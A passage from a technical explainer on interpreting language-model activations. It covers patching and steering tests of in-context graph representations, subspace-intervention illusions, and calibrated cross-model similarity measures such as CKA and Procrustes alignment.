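The paper's causal evidence comes from two interventions. One was activation patching, for which the researchers made 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from the grid and one from the ring, both ending at the same word. They ran the grid prompt and saved the activation at the last position, then ran the ring prompt with the saved activation in place of its own at that position. They measured how far the output moved from favouring the word's neighbours on the ring towards favouring its neighbours on the grid, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

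The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The effect at layer 30 was almost bound to be high because the network has nearly finished computing its prediction by then. Replacing the whole activation at the last position therefore replaces the prediction, however the model computed it.

To try to rule out copying, the researchers looked separately at valid grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. From layer 26 onwards, patching favoured these words too. However, the saved activation came from a 1,400-token grid prompt, in which a walk crosses each link about 58 times on average. The model had many chances to copy these links during that run, so their absence from the ring prompt doesn't rule out copying.

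Steering is a more demanding test because it adds the same vector in every prompt. The researchers subtracted the mean activation for ring prompts from the mean for grid prompts, then added multiples of this difference to the activations for other ring prompts. Adding five times the difference moved the output 45% of the way towards the grid, averaged over layers 20 to 28. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and a vector computed from shuffled labels moved it about −1%. The model's activations therefore contain a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt and affects the prediction.

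But adding the difference once, at its natural size, moved the output only 9% of the way. Most of what separates the predictions for the two graphs must depend on the current word or the particular prompt. The steering vector also had much less effect on the links that were missing from the ring prompt. And if the words stay in the same places on each graph, the vector may favour words that are more often valid on the grid. Computing it from some arrangements of the words and applying it to others would test this.

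Kowalyshyn and colleagues accept that induction circuits contribute. Their results so far are compatible with a second mechanism, but copying could explain most of them. A more decisive test would leave the same link out of every walk, so that the shortest remaining route between the two words it joined is three steps. If the model infers the grid from the remaining links, then after one of these words it should still give the other more probability than it gives other words three steps away. Copying alone should not produce this difference.

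### When changing a subspace gives a false answer

Patching a whole activation changes everything in it, so it can't show which part matters. To test a particular plane or direction, researchers change only that part of the activation, as Park and colleagues did. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a test can make a direction seem to carry information the model uses when it doesn't.

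For example, suppose the activations have two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. Coordinate $a$ is 1 for words on the left of a grid and −1 for words on the right, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate $b$ affects the output, but it is normally 0 for every word, so it carries no information. We can then test the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$.

1. A word on the left has the activation $(1,0)$ and a score of $1/\sqrt2$ along $v$. A word on the right has $(-1,0)$ and a score of $-1/\sqrt2$.
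2. Giving the left word the right word's score changes it by $-\sqrt2$ along $v$, which is the same as adding $(-1,-1)$.
3. The new activation is $(0,-1)$. Coordinate $b$ is now −1, a value it never has in normal use, and the output changes.

The intervention has opened a route from the word's position to the output that the model doesn't normally use, which makes $v$ seem to carry the position. Changing $a$ alone would have no effect, and there is no difference in $b$ to transfer. Makelov and colleagues found this in real language models, in tasks such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They don't reject the method as a whole, and they also gave an example in which a subspace intervention worked as intended.

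Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under the original definition, and that the illusions seen in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The definition needs care because almost any direction can be split into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that doesn't, so the presence of the second part doesn't show that a direction is spurious. It is more useful to check whether the first part differs between inputs in normal use, and whether changing only that part has the same effect as changing the whole direction.

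The risk depends on how the analyst found the direction. Distributed alignment search trains a direction to change the output, so it can find a diagonal like $v$ if $v$ has that effect. PCA doesn't use the output. If $b$ is the same for every word, it has no variance among the class means, so no component with nonzero variance can include it. This makes the exact illusion in the example unlikely in Park and colleagues' experiment.

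A milder version is still possible. Suppose PC1 combines a large coordinate that follows the grid but has no effect on the prediction with a smaller one that identifies the word and does have an effect. Moving the activation along PC1 would change the prediction through the smaller coordinate, while the plot would mostly show the larger one. The analyst would be wrong to conclude from this change that the grid affects the prediction.

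### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) describes a more general problem. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. PCA finds features of the activations. Some of these may also be features of the model, but PCA does not guarantee this.

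If Arditi is right, the model uses the previous word but not the grid that the plot shows. The previous-token heads pass on only that word. Because the text is a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one, and the analyst's averaging over many occurrences combines these neighbours into a grid. According to Park and colleagues, however, later layers do use the grid.

An experiment could test the two accounts without switching off any heads. At a layer after the previous-token heads, the researcher would swap the words' locations within the grid plane, moving "apple" to where "sand" was, "sand" to where "milk" was, and so on, with the same swap at every position in the prompt. The words would be as easy to tell apart as before, and nothing outside the plane would change, but neighbours on the graph would no longer be neighbours in the plane. If later layers rely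 on the distances between words, accuracy should fall. If they only identify the current word and look up what followed it, accuracy should fall much less.

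## How are results from different models compared?

Most of the graph-tracing evidence so far comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues repeated their experiments on four other models to find out whether those behave the same way. For the grid and the hexagonal lattice, they plotted the last layer of every model. For the ring, they chose a layer separately for each model, and in one model they also chose a different pair of components.

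| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Layer of the ring plot | Relative depth | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 14 | 88% | PC2 and PC3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 4,096 | 10 | 31% | PC1 and PC2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 16 | 62% | PC1 and PC2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 3,584 | 20 | 48% | PC1 and PC2 |

The grid and lattice plots are better evidence of replication, because the same rule (last layer, first two components) gave the expected shape in all four models. The ring plots support only the weaker claim that each model has at least one layer where a plane of leading components shows the ring.

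Chance is unlikely to explain even the rings. The four models have 116 layers in total. By the earlier count for ten words, searching every plane in every layer should produce only 0.02 exact matches by chance. Allowing one word out of place raises the expected number to 1.6, but if the models were independent, the probability of finding at least one match in each of the four would still be at most about 2%. They aren't fully independent, because they come from two families and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a further-trained version of the original model.

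The choice of layer weakens any comparison between the models. The ring may rank lower in Llama-3.2-1B because the model is small, or because layer 14 is almost its last layer while the other plots come from earlier layers. The plots also don't show how many layers of each model lack a ring.

The energy curves avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on a choice of components. Park and colleagues plotted energy and accuracy against context length for all three graphs, at two layers per model. In every case, energy reached its minimum before accuracy started to improve, so this order is not specific to Llama-3.1-8B, although timing alone cannot show that one causes the other.

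### Why components don't correspond between models

PC2 in one model may represent something different from PC2 in another. Suppose two models contain the same ring, whose two components each have variance 3, and both models also have a component for word frequency. If the frequency component has variance 2 in the first model and 4 in the second, the ring is in PC1 and PC2 of the first model but in PC2 and PC3 of the second.

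Even when the numbers match, arbitrary signs and tied components can leave one model's plot a mirrored or rotated copy of the other's.

The directions themselves are even harder to compare. A component of Llama-3.2-1B is a list of 2,048 numbers and a component of Gemma-2-9B is a list of 3,584, so the cosine between them isn't defined. Equal widths wouldn't help, because training gives two separately trained networks no reason to use their 17th coordinate for the same thing. (A model and its further-trained version are an exception, since they start from the same weights.)

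The scale of the activations also differs between models. In Park and colleagues' plots of the grid, the axes extend to about ±8 for Llama-3.2-1B and about ±100 for Gemma-2-9B. For a grid of the same shape, raw energy would be more than a hundred times larger in Gemma-2-9B.

### Three measures that ignore rotation

If two models read the same 16 words, an analyst can check whether words that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Let $X$ hold the class means from one model and $Y$ those from the other, with one row per word in the same order and each column centred. The two matrices can have different numbers of columns.

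The simplest measure compares the distances between words in each model. For 16 words, each model gives a list of 120 pairwise distances, and the analyst computes the correlation between the two lists. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a model's points doesn't change the distances, and multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the correlation.

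Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead. The matrix $K = XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of words in the first model, and $L = YY^\top$ does the same for the second. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}}.$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, so it can be computed from dot products. The two approaches therefore use the same information but weight it differently.

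Procrustes alignment rotates one set of points to fit the other. After scaling $X$ and $Y$ so that each has a total squared length of one, the analyst looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings them closest together:

$$\min_Q \|X - YQ\|^2 = 2 - 2\sum_k s_k,$$

where the $s_k$ are the singular values of $X^\top Y$. If the models have different widths, she first adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. The result is 0 for identical shapes and 2 for shapes with nothing in common. Unlike the other two measures, this one also produces a picture, because she can draw the rotated points on top of the others.

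### A ring of four words, rotated and reordered

Three models might represent a ring of four words, in the order apple, bird, sand, milk. Model A places the words in that order at the corners of a square. Model B produces the same square rotated by 45°. Model C also produces a square, but with bird and sand swapped.

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
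| bird | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) |
| sand | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) |
| milk | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |

Comparing A and B one component at a time is misleading. Their horizontal scores are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71), which have a correlation of only 0.71. With a rotation of 90°, it would be zero.

In both models, neighbours on the ring are 1.41 apart and opposite words are 2 apart, so the correlation between the distances is 1. For CKA, write the rotation as $R$, so that $Y = XR$. Then $YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so CKA is 1. For Procrustes alignment, each matrix has a total squared length of 4, so the analyst divides both by 2. The singular values of $X^\top Y$ are then ½ and ½, and the remaining distance is $2 - 2(½ + ½) = 0$.

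Model C would look as good as A in a plot without labels. Its pairwise distances have a correlation of −0.5 with A's, because points that are opposite in one model are neighbours in the other. The Procrustes distance rises to 1. But CKA is still 0.5, which a reader could mistake for moderate agreement.

### Why unrelated activations can score high

Four words can go around a ring in only three different orders. Randomly shuffling model B's words gives a CKA with model A of 1 for one of these orders and 0.5 for the other two. The average is 0.67, so a score of 0.5 is worse than chance. The distance correlation is 1 for the first order and −0.5 for the other two, so it averages zero over the same shuffles.

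The average CKA over all shuffles has a simple formula. Averaging $L$ over every order of its rows and columns leaves a matrix that treats all words alike, and the numerator becomes $\operatorname{tr}(K)\operatorname{tr}(L)/(n-1)$. Dividing by the denominator gives

$$\text{average CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad r_X = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} K)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)},$$

with $r_Y$ defined in the same way from $L$. The number $r$ measures how many dimensions the points effectively fill. A perfect ring has $r = 2$, which gives 2/3 for four words and 2/9 for ten. Sixteen unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers each fill almost all of the 15 available dimensions, so two models that have nothing in common would have a CKA of about 0.996. For the class means of a graph-tracing experiment, a raw CKA of 0.99 is thus no evidence of a shared grid.

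The formula also explains a strange result in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), where adding random noise to the activations, or breaking the match between the items, raised the ordinary CKA score. Noise spreads the points over more dimensions, which increases $r$ and therefore the score that unrelated data would get. The paper therefore uses a corrected version of CKA.

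*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that greater model width and depth both inflate similarity scores. For activations spread equally in all $d$ dimensions, the formula above gives a chance level of about $d/(d+n)$ for $n$ items, so wider models look more alike when the number of items is fixed. Depth matters because analysts often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, that would mean picking the highest of 672 scores. In simulations with unrelated activations, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

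### Calibrating against shuffled items

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test that shuffles the items in one model and repeats the search for the best pair of layers each time. They take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and convert the observed score $s$ to

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

If the best match scores 0.70 and $\tau$ is 0.60, the calibrated score is 0.25. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because the maximum is still inflated.

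The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. A test of this hypothesis compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between the models' CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, it reduced the correlation from 0.89 to 0.39.

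The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an item's ten closest items in one model that are also among its ten closest in the other. Its correlation with model ability stayed near 0.85. The score expected by chance is only $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, or about 1% here, regardless of the models' width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but they found little evidence that the models agree on the overall arrangement.

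Two models that agree on which points in a known structure are neighbours may still disagree on its overall shape. For example, two models could agree on each word's neighbours in a ring of ten words, while one has a round ring and the other has a ring folded into a figure of eight.

### Bias that shuffling doesn't remove

An analyst who wants to draw conclusions beyond the items and neurons she measured has to estimate similarity from a limited sample. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no formula can do this without bias for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. They recommend a related quantity, $\|K - L\|^2$ with both matrices scaled for the number of neurons and items, which does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks as either number grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have.

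*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular correction to CKA accounts for the limited number of items but not for the limited number of neurons. As a result, the corrected score can be arbitrarily low even when the representations match perfectly.

These corrections matter most for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons. In a language model the analyst can record every coordinate, and in graph tracing the 16 words make up the whole graph. The alternative that Xiong and colleagues recommend also keeps the scale of the activations, so the difference between ±8 and ±100 would dominate a comparison of Llama-3.2-1B with Gemma-2-9B. Dividing each matrix by its own size removes the scale but turns the quantity into $2 - 2\,\text{CKA}$, which brings back the bias.

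Two models' activations can also be similar for reasons unrelated to the graph. Both models have learned from ordinary text that "apple" resembles "orange", so their activations would be similar before either had read any of the walk. One way to avoid this is to place the words differently for each model and match activations by position on the graph. The top left word might be "apple" for one model and "sand" for the other, so any remaining similarity can't come from the words' usual meanings.

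### Comparing every model with the graph itself

When the expected structure is known, the analyst can compare each model with the graph and doesn't need to compare the models with one another. Lepori and colleagues did this in their replication, which covered Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2-13B. They used 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. They averaged over the most recent 50 tokens of a walk for the grids and 50 pairs of neighbours for the lines.

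Their distance correlation is the correlation, across pairs of words, between the distance separating the words' mean activations and the number of steps between the words on the graph. (Statisticians use the same name for a different measure.) It can be below 1 even for a perfect result. On a flat, evenly spaced 4-by-4 grid, opposite corners are six steps apart but only 4.2 units apart in a straight line, and the correlation over all 120 pairs is 0.96.

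An analyst can use the other measure, normalised energy, to compare models on the same graph but not results from different graphs, because its value for unrelated points depends on how many of the pairs are links.

| Graph | Linked pairs | Unrelated points | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 grid | 24 of 120 | 0.20 | 0.037 |
| 5-by-5 grid | 40 of 300 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Line of 16 | 15 of 120 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
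| Line of 25 | 24 of 300 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.10 would be half the chance level on the smaller grid but above the chance level on the longer line. Papers also sometimes use the same name for different measures. The normalised energy that Park and colleagues plot for Llama-3.1-8B on the 4-by-4 grid goes well below 0.037, which is impossible under the definition that Lepori and colleagues use, so the values in the two papers are not directly comparable.

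Energy and distance correlation can also lead to different conclusions about the same activations. Suppose a flat 4-by-4 grid accounts for 20% of the variance among the means, and the other 80% is noise spread over thousands of dimensions. The noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so the distance correlation falls only from 0.96 to 0.95. The normalised energy rises from 0.04 to 0.17, close to the 0.20 of unrelated points. The correlation measures whether the arrangement is right, while the energy also depends on how much of the variance that arrangement accounts for.

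### Structure that forms and then degrades

The models generally replicated the original result. Lepori and colleagues first show Gemma 3 12B on the 5-by-5 grid. As the context grew, energy fell and distance correlation rose on average across 50 random placements of the words.

Other combinations behaved differently. In OLMo-2-13B, the line of 16 words formed quickly but collapsed much later in the context. In Gemma 3 4B, the 5-by-5 grid was less well-behaved, although the distance correlation still increased. Large unstructured variation could produce that pattern, as the example above shows, but the paper doesn't test whether it did.

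For each combination, Lepori and colleagues ran later experiments at the context length with the highest distance correlation, averaged over the last and third-to-last layers. These lengths range from 100 to 1,600. For OLMo-2-13B on the line of 16, the best length was 150 when the sequence was part of the model's own reply and 1,400 when it was in the user's message. After an early peak, the score may level off with some noise rather than collapse.

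Context length is therefore another setting that can hide a structure or make it look clearer than it is. Testing every model at 1,400 tokens could miss a structure that formed at 150 and later collapsed, while reporting only each model's best length would hide the collapse. A curve over all lengths shows both the structure and its collapse. This replication involves fewer choices per model than the ring plots in the original study, because both measures use every dimension and the replication counts its two layers from the end in every model.

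### Matching a component through shared roles

Sometimes there is no known graph, and researchers want to know whether a component found in one model exists in others. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for the characters that language models can play. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions. The researchers dropped answers that didn't fit the role, averaged the middle-layer activations over the remaining answers, and ran PCA on the resulting role vectors.

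The three models have different widths, so their first components can't be compared directly. Instead, Lu and colleagues took the cosine between each model's first component and each of its role vectors. This produced a list for each model with one entry per role, so they could correlate the lists across models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
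| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | near zero |

PC1 runs from roles such as reviewer and consultant to fantastical characters such as ghosts. The models' default character, the helpful assistant, lies almost at one extreme of PC1 but in the middle range of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the default character the Assistant Axis.

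The match for PC1 is much better evidence than three similar-looking plots would be, because it is based on hundreds of roles. The lower correlations for PC2 and PC3 are harder to interpret. They fell by different amounts, which wouldn't happen if Gemma had the same plane as Qwen with the axes rotated within it. Gemma could still have the same structure spread over several later components. Comparing the spaces spanned by the two models' first ten components would show whether it is there.

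Part of the agreement may also come from the text instead of the models. All three models received the same instructions and questions, and a ghost's answers differ from a consultant's in ways that would show up in any language model's activations. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components in the base version of Gemma, and suggest that the model had these axes before it was trained as an assistant. But they ran the base model on answers that the trained version had written, so both processed the same text.

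Lu and colleagues advise against relying on the component number to find this axis in new models, since it may not be PC1. They recommend computing the difference between the default character and the average role, which is defined the same way in every model. In the models they studied, the cosine similarity between this difference and PC1 is above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer.

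### How high could the score have been?

Directions within one model can be compared by their cosine. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately for 30 languages other than English. The cosines between these axes and the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

A low cosine could mean that the axes differ or that one of them is badly estimated. To check, the study repeated the Swahili measurement, and the two Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886. Two independent runs at the study's usual setting had a cosine of 0.969. If the true Swahili and English axes were identical and the noise in the runs were independent, the measured cosine between them would be about $\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.969} = 0.93$. The observed cosine of 0.378 is far lower, so noise explains little of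 the difference.

Comparisons between models need the same kind of ceiling. If two sets of random walks through the same model give distance matrices that correlate at only 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between two models is close to the best we could expect.

### A protocol for several models

A comparison of a ring or grid across models could run as follows.

1. Explore one model freely. Then write down the words, the prompts, the context lengths, the averaging window, the layer and the components.
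2. State the layer in a form that applies to every model, such as a share of the total depth. Layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B is 81% of the way through, which corresponds to layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B, 21 of Gemma-2-2B and 34 of Gemma-2-9B.
3. Run the other models without changing anything. If a tokeniser splits one of the words in two, replace the word in all the models.
4. Score every model with the same measure against the same graph, and add the share of variance in the plotted plane. Distance correlation works for a full set of activations, and Procrustes distance to the ideal drawing works for a plot.
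5. Shuffle the words to find the chance level for each model, and repeat the measurement with new walks to find the ceiling.
6. Report the score of every model, including those where the structure didn't appear.

Choosing layers at the same relative depth is only a convention, because two models may not perform the same computations at those layers. The advantage is that the analyst can't adjust the choice after seeing the plots. If the rule fails, she can still search the other layers, as long as she reports those results separately.

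Suppose the rule is to plot PC1 and PC2, but Llama-3.2-1B has its ring in PC2 and PC3 at the chosen layer. The report should count this model as a failure of the rule and then show the ring in PC2 and PC3 as an exploratory finding. A researcher who expects such shifts can instead write a rule that allows for them from the start, such as "the pair among the first four components that best matches the ring". Four components give six planes to search in every model, so the researcher must search the same six for each shuffle of the words.
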